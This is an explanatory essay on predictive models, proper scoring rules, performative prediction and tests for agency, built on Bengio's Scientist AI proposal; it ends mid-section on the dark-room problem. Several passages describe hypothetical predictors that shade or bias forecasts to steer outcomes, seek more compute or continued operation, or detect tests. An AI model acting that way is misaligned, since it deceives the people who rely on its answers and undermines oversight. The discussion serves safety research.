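# Why a non-agentic predictive model has no goals and does not optimise the world, and how an agentic one differs

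## What a predictive model does

A predictive model, or predictor, is a computer program that takes a question and returns an answer, or a probability for each possible answer. Forecasters use such models to predict weather, floods and financial risk. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, also start out as predictors, because they are first trained to guess the next word of a text.

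The leading AI companies are working on agents, systems that plan and act on their own in pursuit of goals. Researchers do not yet know how to set an agent's goals in a way that rules out unwanted behaviour. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a safer alternative called Scientist AI, which would explain and predict without pursuing any goal. People could use it for research or to check the actions that agents propose.

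### From question to answer

A predictor is a mathematical function that takes a question and returns numbers. For a next-word model, the question is a piece of text. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), uses the example "So long and thanks for". Given this text, a toy model with a four-word vocabulary returns probabilities of 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". A real model returns a probability for every word or word-part in its vocabulary.

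The model's output is a list of probabilities for the next word. To produce text, a further step picks one word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the passage and runs the model again on the longer passage. Question answering works the same way. After "Who wrote *The Origin of Species*?", "Charles" is a very probable next word because the training text contains many questions followed by their answers.

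The second example is a model that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, a rush of depositors to withdraw their money at once. It takes a bank's accounts and some recent news and returns the probability of a run in the next three months. *Failing Banks*, by Correia, Luck and Verner, uses data on most American commercial banks from 1863 to 2024 and finds that failures are highly predictable from published accounts, because losses mount, solvency deteriorates, and the bank relies more and more on expensive funding from outside its core deposits. Runs are harder to predict. *Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure* (2026) reports that a bank's own finances predict runs with an AUC of 0.69, which is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen bank that had a run above a randomly chosen bank that did not. Coin-flipping scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. For runs that the bank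 survived, the AUC falls to 0.62, and bad news about the wider economy matters more than anything in the bank's accounts. A sensible forecaster of runs therefore gives probabilities and seldom a flat yes or no.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) defines a predictor as a function Q that assigns to each query (x, y) a number Q(y | x) between 0 and 1, where x is the context and y is the statement in question. The function must also be stateless, meaning that its answer depends only on the current query, not on queries it has answered before.

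### One training step, with numbers

An untrained model gives useless answers. Its parameters, also called weights, are adjustable numbers that start at zero or at small random values. Training consists of changing them.

A bank forecaster small enough to work by hand shows how. The model takes two facts about a bank: the percentage of deposits that left last month, and whether the local news was bad (1) or not (0). It multiplies each fact by a weight and adds a constant, which gives a score z. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)) then squeezes the score into the range between 0 and 1, so that it can serve as a probability. Suppose that the weights currently stand at 0.2 and 0.3 and the constant at −0.3. The next training record describes a bank that lost 2 per cent of its deposits amid bad news and then did suffer a run. The model computes:

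z = 0.2 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 − 0.3 = 0.4, which gives a probability of about 0.60.

The model gave the true answer, "run", a probability of 0.6. The loss measures how far this prediction was from the truth. The usual choice is the log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the true answer. Here it is −ln(0.6), or about 0.51. A probability of 1 would have given a loss of zero, and a probability of 0.05 a loss of about 3. The loss grows without limit as the probability given to the true answer approaches zero.

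Next comes gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the parameters. For each parameter it works out the slope of the loss, meaning how much the loss would change if that parameter rose a little, and then moves the parameter the opposite way. The size of the move is the slope times a small constant, the learning rate, here 0.1. For a model of this form the slope is simple: as Jurafsky and Martin (2025) derive in an earlier draft of their textbook, it equals the predicted probability minus the truth, times the input that the parameter multiplies. The truth is 1, because the run happened, so the difference is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4. The slopes are −0.8 for the first weight, −0.4 for the second and −0.4 for the constant. Moving against them raises the three parameters to 0.28, 0.34 and −0.26. On the same record the model now computes:

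z = 0.28 × 2 + 0.34 × 1 − 0.26 = 0.64, which gives a probability of about 0.65.

The loss has dropped from 0.51 to 0.42. If there had been no run on the bank, the difference would have been 0.6 − 0 = 0.6, and the same arithmetic would have lowered the predicted probability of a run to about 0.51.

A large language model goes through the same kind of step with billions of parameters or more. Its loss at each position is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next word. If the text continues with "all", the toy model's probability of 0.44 gives a loss of 0.82. Training then moves forward one word. The textbook's chapter *Large Language Models* explains that the procedure ignores the model's own guess and supplies the word from the text, so the model always predicts from the words that actually came before.

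The small bank model's loss has a single lowest point, and gradient descent will find it. In a neural network with many layers, gradient descent can settle in a dip that is not the lowest one, so the trained network approximates the best predictor of its data.

### Why an honest probability gets the best score

Low loss is useful only if it goes with good probabilities, which depends on the scoring formula. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) describes a game in which a forecaster states a probability, the outcome occurs, and the forecaster receives a penalty that depends on both. Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters can expect the lowest penalty if they state exactly what they believe. The rule is strictly proper if every other statement has a higher expected penalty.

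The idea came out of weather forecasting. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025), Brier looked in 1950 for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not game. He proposed the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 or 0. This quadratic score is now called the Brier score. For the bank above, a forecast of 0.6 for a run that happened receives a penalty of (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16.

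A line of algebra shows why it works. Let q be the forecaster's real probability of a run and p the probability that the forecaster states. The expected Brier penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term does not contain p, so the forecaster cannot change it. The term (p − q)² is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise. For the log loss, the expected penalty is −q ln(p) − (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Setting its slope to zero also gives p = q as the only solution, so both rules are strictly proper.

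Not every reasonable-looking formula has this property. Suppose the penalty were just the distance between p and the outcome, without the square. A forecaster who believes 0.6 would then expect to pay 0.6 − 0.2p, which keeps falling as p rises, and would do best to claim certainty. The expected penalties for that forecaster are:

| Stated probability | Log loss | Brier score | Plain distance |
|---|---|---|---|
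| 0.3 | 0.87 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| 0.6 (the real belief) | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 1 | infinite | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The same mathematics applies to a model in training, with the pattern in the data replacing the forecaster's belief. Waghmare and Ziegel state the general result that, under a strictly proper scoring rule, the average penalty is lowest when the model's probability for each question equals the true probability of the answer given that question. If 60 per cent of banks with similar accounts later suffer runs, the forecaster with the lowest expected loss gives such banks a 0.6 probability of a run. This result concerns the long run. When records are limited and the model is too simple to fit them, the log loss and the Brier score can lead to different models and can rank two imperfect forecasters differently.

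The algebra also assumes that stating a probability has no effect on the outcome, because it treats q as fixed while p varies. McCarthy, who in 1956 gave the first clear statement of what makes a rule proper, stated this assumption explicitly, as Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) point out in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*. The assumption holds for rain but may fail for a bank run, because depositors who read that their bank has a 90 per cent chance of a run may withdraw their money. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) show in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that when forecasts can influence outcomes, the report with the best expected score generally differs from what the forecaster believes.

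### Prior and posterior

The probability a predictor should assign depends on the available evidence, and Bayes' rule specifies how. The predictor starts with a prior, the set of probabilities held before seeing the data, and updates these using the data to get a posterior.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 2 per cent of banks suffer a run in a given year. That is the prior probability of a run for a bank if nothing else is known about it. Its accounts then show a sudden dependence on expensive funding. Suppose that half of the banks that go on to have a run show this sign, and 5 per cent of the others do. Out of 1,000 banks, 20 will have a run, and 10 of those show the sign. Of the remaining 980, 49 show it. The posterior probability of a run for a bank with the sign is therefore 10/59, or about 17 per cent.

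Bengio and colleagues use the same rule on a far larger scale in their 2026 paper. Their prior assigns probabilities to causal models, which are programs that describe how one thing causes another. They suggest giving shorter programs more weight. Conditioning on the dataset shifts probability towards the programs that explain the data well. The posterior is P_n(·) = P_0(· | D_n), where P_0 is the prior and D_n is a dataset of n observations. They would train the predictor Q to approximate P_n as closely as the available computing power allows.

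A predictor of this sort can be wrong in two ways. The posterior may be far from the truth because there was too little data or the prior was bad. In the bank example, 17 per cent is the right answer given the evidence, even if the bank fails the next morning. The trained model may also differ from the posterior because training ended before the model matched it. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest if its answers are calibrated and non-strategic, so an honest predictor can still make either kind of error.

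### Training and deployment

Training sets the model's parameters. Deployment is the use of the finished model, which textbooks on language models usually call inference. In the simplest case, the parameters stay fixed during deployment, so a model that receives a bank's accounts and returns 0.17 is unchanged afterwards. A regulator or a depositor may act on the forecast. What later happens to the bank affects the parameters only if the developers collect the new outcome and train the model on it.

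Jurafsky and Martin list four stages in training a commercial language model. The first is pretraining, the next-word training described above, which uses billions of words of text, mostly from the web. Instruction tuning continues next-word prediction on examples of instructions and good responses. In preference alignment, developers train the model to produce responses that people or another model have chosen over alternatives. In the last stage, they use reinforcement learning, which trains the model by reward, on problems with checkable answers. A chatbot has gone through all four stages, while the next-word model in the running example has had only pretraining.

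### The question

Predicting words well requires a great deal of knowledge. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with sentences that are missing a word. Completing "The square root of 4 is" requires some arithmetic, and naming the author of *A Room of One's Own* requires some literary history. A model pretrained on enough such gaps learns a great deal about language and the world, though nobody entered the facts one by one.

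Some of the information in a predictive model concerns how to change things. A good forecaster of bank runs has to give different probabilities for a bank with a rumour going round about it and the same bank without one. Someone could ask it about a hundred different rumours and rank them by how likely each is to empty the bank. The model's own forecasts can also influence depositors. Publishing a forecast of 0.99 might start the run and so make the forecast correct.

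One natural objection that Bengio and colleagues raise to their 2026 proposal is that a capable enough system, trained to minimise its prediction error, might learn to influence the world it is supposed to model. A very accurate predictor would contain much of what anyone would need to change the world, and people would act on its answers.

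## What makes a prediction model agentic

A prediction model needs more than influence over the world to be an agent. A falling barometer can keep a fishing fleet in harbour, but nobody calls the barometer an agent. Likewise, a model that forecasts bank runs may lead people to move a great deal of money without being an agent. Researchers have proposed several accounts of what else agency requires, and these accounts conflict on whether some quite simple machines are agents.

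Economists and computer scientists usually define a rational agent as one that acts as though it had beliefs about the world and preferences among outcomes, and that picks the action with the highest expected value. Real agents only approximate this, so Bengio and colleagues (2025) treat agency as a matter of degree and break it into three properties.

### Intelligence, affordances and goals

Bengio and colleagues define intelligence as the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it. Affordances are the ways a system can act on the world, such as through a robot arm, a bank account or an internet connection. Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer some outcomes to others. A chess program is goal-directed because it favours winning over losing. This preference is arbitrary in that a programmer could have built much the same program to lose. A system needs all three properties to pose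 the dangers that worry Bengio and colleagues, so removing one should remove most of the risk. Their Scientist AI would be intelligent, but as a safety margin it would have both no goals and very few affordances.

Having few affordances means that the predictor can only return probabilities. Ideally it does not even choose which probability to return, because a given world model and question have exactly one correct probability. A trained network only approximates that probability, which leaves some room for its answers to vary. Those answers can also affect the world, and how much depends heavily on who reads them. For example, a regulator could close a bank because of a prediction. Whether a predictor is non-agentic therefore depends mostly on its lack of goals.

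One argument is that a classifier trained with the ordinary log loss has no goal, because that loss follows naturally from making observations, but that a classifier whose developers artificially give one class twice the weight does have a preference. Suppose the bank forecaster's loss counts double whenever a run occurs, and let q be the true probability of a run and p the stated one. The expected loss is then −2q ln(p) − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 2q/(1 + q). The best-scoring answer is 0.75 for a bank with a true probability of 0.6, and 0.29 for a bank at 0.17.

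A badly calibrated model that exaggerates the risk of bank runs would exaggerate just as much if nobody read its forecasts, or if publishing them prevented runs instead of causing them. Its bias therefore isn't aimed at any effect on the world. A definition of agency based on preference alone would group this model with one that distorts its forecasts to start a panic, even though only the second is trying to influence events.

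### Acting for a reason

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that agents are systems that would adapt their policy, meaning their rule for choosing actions, if their actions influenced the world in a different way. By this definition, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would set a different price if it learned that its customers cared more about cost. A rock that happens to fit a pipe exactly is not an agent. It stops the water very well, but it would have been the same size if the pipe had been wider.

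In the main example, a mouse stands on the middle of three squares on an icy floor and can go left or right. Because of the ice, it has a 0.75 probability of ending up on the side it chose and otherwise ends up on the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left gets it with probability 0.3. If the floor were so slippery that the mouse reached its chosen side only a quarter of the time, these two probabilities would swap, and a mouse that had had time to learn about the new ice would go left.

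Many things respond to changes in the world without being agents, so Kenton and colleagues add a further check. They remove the effects of a system's action and see whether the system still adjusts that action when the world changes. An agent would stop adjusting it. For example, a mouse whose steps no longer move it has no reason to fit them to the position of the cheese. A good weather forecaster's answers change when the climate changes, and they would change just as much if nobody used them, so the forecaster is not an agent by this check.

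On this definition an honest predictor is not an agent, and one that shades its answers to calm depositors is. Applying the definition to trained models brings two difficulties, however. A finished model whose parameters stay fixed cannot adapt its policy to anything. Kenton and colleagues accept the consequence: a frozen policy that came out of reinforcement learning is in general not an agent, but the policy together with its training process is, because training would have produced a different policy if actions had had different effects. Simple agents, they conclude, get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. Anyone who examined only the finished network would acquit nearly everything. (Language models are a partial exception, because a user can describe the changed effects in the question itself.)

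The other difficulty is that the method in *Discovering Agents* can classify a predictor as a decision-maker. In a common form of reinforcement learning, a critic predicts the reward from each possible action, and an actor chooses the action with the highest prediction. The critic only predicts. Its training score is minus the squared difference between the reward it predicted for the chosen action and the reward that arrived. The algorithm still labels the critic an agent, with accuracy as its utility. It could label any predictor an agent if the modeller's diagram showed the predictor's answers affecting its loss. Aiming at accuracy is very different from aiming to cause bank runs, but the difference shrinks if a system can make its answers more accurate by changing the world.

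### Measuring agency in bits

Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, puts agency on a scale from zero, for the laws of physics, up to systems that could defeat human beings who are trying to stop them. (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report what it knows.) A system scores higher the more reliably it reaches its goals despite chance and opponents.

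The game of Go supplies the numbers. Suppose that at each turn only 1 move in 100 is good, and that beating a reasonable opponent takes about 100 good moves. A player who moves at random then finds a winning sequence with probability

0.01^100 = 10^−200.

The score is the negative base-2 logarithm of this probability, measured in bits, where each bit represents one halving of the probability. Here the score is 200 × log₂(10), or about 664 bits, and each good move contributes about 6.6 bits. Similarly, Bengio and colleagues (2026) treat it as a behavioural sign of intention when a system reliably produces an outcome that unaimed behaviour would almost never reach.

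An improbable result does not by itself show agency. Random guessing would correctly answer 664 yes-or-no questions, each with even odds, about once in 10^200 attempts. A forecaster that answers them all correctly has shown a great deal of knowledge but no agency. Improbability measures agency only when the target is a state of the world that the system's outputs bring about, and even then someone has to establish that the system was aiming at it.

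*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to measure how goal-directed a system is towards a specified goal. It follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that people may credit a system with goals when doing so helps them to predict it. Suppose a mouse can run in two directions and runs towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The hypothesis that it wants the cheese allows for any level of skill, from random to perfect, and the method uses the level that best fits the mouse's behaviour. The average log probability of the mouse's moves is then 0.8 ln(0.8) + 0.2 ln(0.2) = −0.50, compared with ln(0.5) = −0.69 if the mouse is assumed to move at random. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness towards the cheese. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options. A mouse that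 always runs away from it gets the same score, because consistency in either direction makes its moves easier to predict.

For a series of choices, the maximum is the sum of the logarithms of the number of options at each choice. With base-2 logarithms, 100 choices among 100 moves give 664 bits, the same as in Bengio's example.

MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system scores zero on goal-directedness for any goal it cannot affect. A forecaster whose answers nobody reads therefore has no goal-directedness towards bank runs. If people do read the answers, the score can be misleading. Suppose, with invented figures, that an honest forecaster labels 90 per cent of banks "safe" and 10 per cent "at risk", and that a "safe" label calms depositors equally at every bank. If the forecaster wanted to prevent runs, we would expect "safe" labels, and at the best-fitting level of skill we would give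 them a probability of 0.9. The score is 0.9 ln(0.9) + 0.1 ln(0.1) − ln(0.5) = 0.37, nearly twice the mouse's, even though the forecaster only reported on the banks' accounts.

The measure is limited because it uses only the behaviour that happened to occur. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that deliberately changing the system's surroundings, as Kenton and colleagues do, might separate true goals from spurious ones. In the example, we could test this by making "safe" labels alarm depositors instead of calming them. An honest forecaster would still label the same banks "safe".

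They also warn about the choice of target. Any system that always returns the same output for the same input can get the maximum score for the "goal" of producing the outputs it produces, so scoring a language model against its own text would be uninformative. A low score may also mean that nobody measured the right variable.

### Thermostats, route planners and simulated worlds

A thermostat acts on the world and favours 20 degrees over 15, so it has an affordance and a goal of sorts, with next to no intelligence. Its score in bits is still surprisingly high. If it switches the heater on or off once a minute, and every choice matters, it accumulates one bit a minute and passes the Go player's total in a little over eleven hours. Because the count grows with the number of choices, it is a poor guide to how dangerous a system is unless one also considers how hard the choices are and what they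 affect.

Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, conclude that a thermostat by itself is not an agent. If the heater were rewired to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold. They do count the thermostat and its designers together as an agent, because the designers would have built the thermostat differently if they had known about the change.

A route planner is harder to place. It takes a map, traffic data and a destination, and returns the route with the shortest expected travel time. Close a bridge and the route changes, so the answer clearly depends on what driving each route would lead to. But "Which route is fastest?" is a question of fact, and the closed bridge is part of the evidence. To find out whether the planner steers anyone, leave the roads and the traffic alone and change only what follows from showing the answer. Suppose that a café on the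 northern route starts to pay the planner's owner for every customer. A planner that answers the question keeps returning the same route, while one built to raise revenue sends more drivers north. (If so many drivers follow the advice that the advice creates the traffic, the effects of the answer become part of the question, and the case is no longer so simple.)

Bengio uses a physics simulator as his example of a system without preferences. It takes the state of the world at one moment and computes the next. If the starting state includes a hungry mouse, the simulated mouse will hunt for cheese and change direction when the ice changes. The mouse behaves like an agent, but the simulator applies the same equations to the mouse, the ice and the cheese, whatever its users intend to do with the result. Bengio and colleagues rely on this separation between the simulator and the simulated agent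 when they distinguish honestly predicting what agents will do from making predictions in order to influence outcomes. A user can still supply a goal, for instance by running the simulator on thousands of possible plans and carrying out the one that ends best.

### The chess-move objection

The 2025 paper counts a chess program as goal-directed and a classifier trained with log loss as not goal-directed. A critic on an online forum objected that the same model can be both.

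Suppose developers train a model on records of finished chess games, with the log loss, to return the probability that a player who makes a given move in a given position goes on to win. The model is a classifier, so on the 2025 account it has no goals. If the developers add a few lines of code that run the model on every legal move and play the one with the highest probability, they get a chess program, perhaps a strong one. On the same account, this program prefers winning to losing. The model inside it is unchanged, though people now call its outputs "moves" instead of "classifications".

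If a new label is enough to turn a non-agent into an agent, then "non-agentic" describes how people view the model more than the model itself. The critic extended this point to language models. All of them can be described as merely predicting the next word, including those that carry out long tasks on a computer, so the fact that a system can be described as passive is no evidence about what it will do.

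In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, the philosophers Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) reach a similar conclusion about measurement. They hold that a score for goal-directedness reflects only the fit between a system and the formal model that somebody chose for it. In one of their examples, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it moves. Determined pursuit and aimless wandering then look the same, so whether the mouse counts as seeking the black hole depends on how the modeller describes its options. They also point out that a mouse that eats cheese might be after this piece, any piece, or an end to hunger, and that its goal can always be described more finely. An experiment by MacDermott and colleagues supports this. They had a simulated agent move optimally on a small grid towards a goal region four squares long. The agent scored 18.9 for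 the goal they had set, but 35.4 for a goal that their algorithm inferred from its behaviour, because the agent always went to the nearest squares and so looked as if it wanted only those.

The best way to tell whether a model that rates moves in a game is agentic is to test what its ratings depend on. Suppose we connect the model to a player that always makes the lowest-rated move, and describe that player in the model's input. A model that reports each move's chance of winning will still rate good moves high, and the player will lose. But if the model is trying to win, it will give the best move the lowest rating so that the player makes it. The result is the same whether we call the model's outputs moves or classifications.

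It also matters which effects the outputs depend on. The complete chess program selects moves only for their effects on the board, so its agency is limited to chess. If its owner decides to switch it off after its next win, it will still play to win. A system whose outputs depended on their effects on its owner, or on the electricity supply, would be a much more serious matter.

So the difference is not purely verbal, but part of the objection still holds. A few lines of code turned the rating model into a player, so showing that a model is non-agentic does not show that the system built around it is. Bengio and colleagues warn in their 2025 paper that a user could turn the Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do and then doing it. There is also no neutral way to decide where the system ends. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that whether something counts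 as a decision depends on which variables the modeller includes. In their example, the critic has the goal of accuracy when analysed separately, but the critic and actor analysed together have the goal of influencing the reward.

The worry about ever finer goals has less force here, because a tester can notice that a predictor's answers shift with their effects without knowing which goal it has. But the tester must choose which effects to vary, and the predictor might respond only to one that nobody thought of. A shift in the answers is therefore strong evidence of agency, but finding no shift rules out agency only for the questions and effects tested.

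### A working test

The reply to the chess objection applies to any predictor. We can test whether a predictor is agentic by changing what its answer would cause, holding the evidence fixed, and checking whether the answer changes for that reason.

To test the bank forecaster, we could ask for the probability that a certain bank suffered a run last quarter, giving it the bank's accounts but no record of what happened. We would ask twice, with the same accounts and news, and change only where the answer will go. In one version it will go into a sealed archive, and in the other it will appear on tomorrow's front page, where a high figure would start a panic. This difference gives no information about last quarter, so a non-agentic predictor that returns 0.17 for the archive also returns 0.17 for the front page. A predictor that shades its answers to keep depositors calm might return 0.17 for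 the archive and 0.05 for the front page.

The question must be about something that publication cannot affect. If it were about next quarter, a front-page story would be a real cause of a run, and an honest forecaster would have to account for it.

The two answers could differ even if the predictor was not choosing an answer for its effect, because the words "front page" may appear near stories of failing banks in the training text. An experimenter can check by reversing the effect, adding to the question that readers distrust this newspaper and will take a low figure as a sign of a cover-up. A predictor that reacts only to the words "front page" should shift in the same direction as before, whereas one that aims to keep readers calm will now raise its figure. If the question states that nobody will act on the answer, the second kind of predictor has no reason to shift. Such experiments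 are harder to interpret with language models, because these models may detect signs that they are being tested.

The same test applies to the training process, which matters because a finished model may be unable to detect a change in its effects. In this form, the test is whether training on the same data would produce a different model if the model's answers had different effects. The forecaster that counts each run twice is inaccurate but not agentic. It passes both forms of the test because it overstates the risk of a run by the same amount whoever reads the forecast and whatever they do next.

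## Giving the best answer and minimising prediction error

The statement that a predictor minimises prediction error can mean three different things. It might seem to mean that even a predictor that ignores the effects of its answers has one goal, which is to be right. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues consider where such a goal could lead. Capable systems with a lasting goal tend to adopt further goals that serve it, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources, and an objector may argue that the goal of accurate prediction is no exception.

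"Minimising prediction error" can refer to training. Gradient descent adjusted the bank forecaster's parameters to lower its error on the record of a past run. The training program did this minimising, and it changed only those parameters.

The finished model does not minimise prediction error, although people also say that it does. It multiplies, adds and returns a prediction such as 0.17. It does not calculate a loss, because a loss compares an answer with the truth, which nobody knows yet. Its errors are small because of how training set its parameters.

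Finally, the phrase can describe an agent whose goal is to have low error in the future. Such an agent would compare possible answers by the errors it expects to follow from them. It might therefore try to make events easier to predict, or obtain more computing power to predict them better. Bengio warned in his 2025 talk that optimising a predictor to reduce the errors it makes after deployment would give it an incentive to bias its predictions so that engineers provide more computing power. Only an agent of this kind has a reason to act on the world. It is easy to confuse with an ordinary trained model because the same loss formula can appear in the model's training program and in the agent's goal.

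### Two rules

The difference is easiest to see in two rules for choosing an answer. Let E be the evidence, Y the outcome and a a possible answer. "Answerer" and "error-minimiser" are names for systems that follow these rules:

| Answerer | Error-minimiser |
|---|---|
| Return the a that maximises P(Y = a given E). | Return the a that minimises the expected loss, given E and the publication of a. |

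Suppose that a wrong answer costs 1 and a right one costs nothing. The expected loss from publishing a is then

1 − P(Y = a given E and the publication of a),

so the error-minimiser picks the answer that is most likely to be true once people have read it. The answerer compares all the possible answers against a single set of probabilities. The error-minimiser uses a different set for each answer, because each answer may change what happens next.

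If publication does not affect Y, then P(Y = a given E and the publication of a) equals P(Y = a given E) for every a, so the two rules choose the same answer. In that case, the answerer and the error-minimiser also give the same probability forecasts under the log loss or the Brier score, since both report the true probability.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, state this for whole models. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that arises when people act on the predictions of a model with parameters θ. In ordinary machine learning, the best model has the lowest expected loss on a fixed distribution. A "performatively optimal" model has the lowest expected loss on D(θ), the distribution that its own predictions bring about. If D(θ) is the same for every θ, the two definitions give the same model.

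Giving the best answer and minimising prediction error lead to the same forecast when the forecast can't affect the outcome, so ten years of correct rain forecasts don't show which rule a model follows. Only questions whose outcomes depend on the published answer can distinguish the two.

### The bank run

Suppose a newspaper will print a forecaster's answer about whether a bank will have a run. If it prints "no run" or nothing, the probability of a run is 0.2. If it prints "run", depositors panic and the probability rises to 0.95.

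On the evidence, "no run" has a probability of 0.8, so the answerer returns "no run" and is wrong 20 per cent of the time. The error-minimiser compares an expected loss of 0.2 for "no run" with 0.05 for "run", so it returns "run". This answer causes the run and is wrong only 5 per cent of the time. Among 100 such banks, 20 would have a run under the answerer and 95 under the error-minimiser, so reducing the error rate by three quarters results in 75 more bank runs.

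Asking for probabilities does not remove the problem. Suppose that depositors react to a printed 0.95 as they would to "run", and to a printed 0.2 as they would to "no run". With logarithms to base 2, which give the log loss in bits, the expected losses are:

−0.2 log₂(0.2) − 0.8 log₂(0.8) ≈ 0.72 bits for the forecast of 0.2;

−0.95 log₂(0.95) − 0.05 log₂(0.05) ≈ 0.29 bits for the forecast of 0.95.

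Each of these forecasts is accurate once published. Banks with a printed 0.2 have runs 20 per cent of the time, and banks with a printed 0.95 have them 95 per cent of the time. An auditor who checked only calibration would therefore approve both forecasters, and one who ranked them by loss would choose the one that empties banks. Oesterheld and colleagues count this as an undesirable incentive even in a forecaster whose reports are roughly accurate, because the forecaster gains by making the outcome less uncertain. (Which forecast to publish when several would prove accurate is a separate problem.)

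The error-minimiser need not know more than the answerer. Bengio and colleagues require their predictor to answer questions about what would happen if a given forecast were published. For this bank, an honest predictor would give a run a probability of 0.95 if the newspaper printed 0.95, and 0.2 if it printed 0.2. An editor who saw both figures would have a very good reason not to forecast a run, because the forecast would make one much more likely. The error-minimiser uses the same figures to pick the answer with the lower error.

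The error-minimiser does not select for bank runs as such either. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a second bank has a 0.6 probability of a run unless the newspaper prints "run". If the newspaper prints it, the central bank lends the bank money and the probability drops to 0.1. The answerer uses the 0.6 probability and returns "run". The loan then makes this forecast wrong 90 per cent of the time. The error-minimiser returns "no run", which is wrong only 60 per cent of the time. This withholds a useful warning, so 60 such banks in 100 suffer a run instead of 10.

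Boeken and colleagues use the term "self-defeating prophecy" for a forecast that makes itself wrong. The second bank shows that the answerer's rule also has a drawback. The answerer's answer is correct about what would happen if the newspaper printed nothing, but it misleads anyone who takes it as a forecast of what will happen now.

### Overshooting

In the first bank example, the error-minimiser at least published an accurate number. When the effect of a forecast grows gradually with the number published, it may not even do that. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin whose chance of landing heads depends partly on the forecast. In a version with figures chosen for this purpose, the chance of heads is

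q = 0.7 + 0.2 × (p − 0.5),

where p is the published probability of heads. The expected Brier penalty is still (p − q)² + q(1 − q), but publication now changes q, so the forecaster can also lower its penalty by making the coin more predictable.

| Published probability | Resulting chance of heads | Expected Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.194 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.188 |
| 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.183 |

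A forecaster who ignored the effect would publish 0.70, which is slightly too low. Publishing 0.75 gives exactly the right probability, but publishing 0.83 gives the lowest expected penalty. Moving from 0.75 to 0.83 adds about 0.004 to the penalty for inaccuracy and subtracts about 0.009 from the part due to the coin's unpredictability. A forecaster who minimises the expected penalty therefore knowingly publishes a number that is too high.

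Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a best-scoring forecast is almost surely inaccurate if it gives no outcome a probability of 0 or 1 and the effect of forecasts on outcomes is smooth and drawn at random from a suitably broad range. They also simulated questions with five possible outcomes and obtained results for 948 randomly generated effects. The straight-line distance between the five probabilities in the best-scoring forecast and the five that resulted from it was 0.10 on average.

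The proposed ways to remove the incentive all hold the outcome probabilities fixed while the forecaster chooses what to report. If the outcome probability q stays at 0.75 while the report p varies, the best report is 0.75, and the forecaster gains nothing by reporting a higher number. The forecaster may still know that its reports move q, but it gets no credit for moving it.

### Lowering error by moving

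Some models reduce their prediction error by acting. The best-known examples come from active inference, a theory of movement developed in neuroscience by Karl Friston and collaborators. *Action Prevents Error* (Vance, 2017) explains that the theory assumes the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and compares the prediction with what arrives. The brain can remove a mismatch by revising its model or by moving the body to change the input. For example, someone who expects 20 degrees and feels 14 can remove the 6-degree error by concluding that the room is cold or by walking to a warmer one.

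According to active inference, a person reaches for a cup by first predicting the sensations of an arm already moving towards it. This prediction takes the place of a separate command to move. Because the arm is still at rest, the actual sensations differ from the predicted ones. Nerve cells that control the muscles respond to this difference by sending a signal, and the arm moves until the sensations match the prediction.

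It would be simpler for the brain to conclude that the arm is at rest, and Vance asks what prevents this. The most prominent answer is that the brain adjusts how much weight it gives to different errors, so that in effect it partly disregards the evidence that the arm is not moving. *An active inference implementation of phototaxis* (2017) describes a simulated agent that steers by light and had little or no ability to move under some combinations of weights.

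*The free energy principle for action and perception* (2017) separates inference from action in an even simpler agent, whose environment varies in temperature from point to point. The agent minimises free energy, a measure closely related to prediction error, and has a built-in expectation about the temperature. At first, when it cannot move, it correctly infers the local temperature, even though this conflicts with its expectation. The researchers later let it move, and it can then reduce the conflict by changing its position.

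The agent had to be given a hard-wired rule for how its movements would change its sensations. Minimising error was not enough to make it act, and it also needed a process that adjusted its movements to lower the error. Gradient descent on old bank records has no such process, since it adjusts the model's parameters and cannot change the banks.

### The dark room

The dark-room problem is the most common objection to theories that explain all behaviour as the reduction of prediction error. The objection is that a creature that only minimised prediction error would find a dark, silent room and stay there, because it could predict darkness and never be wrong.

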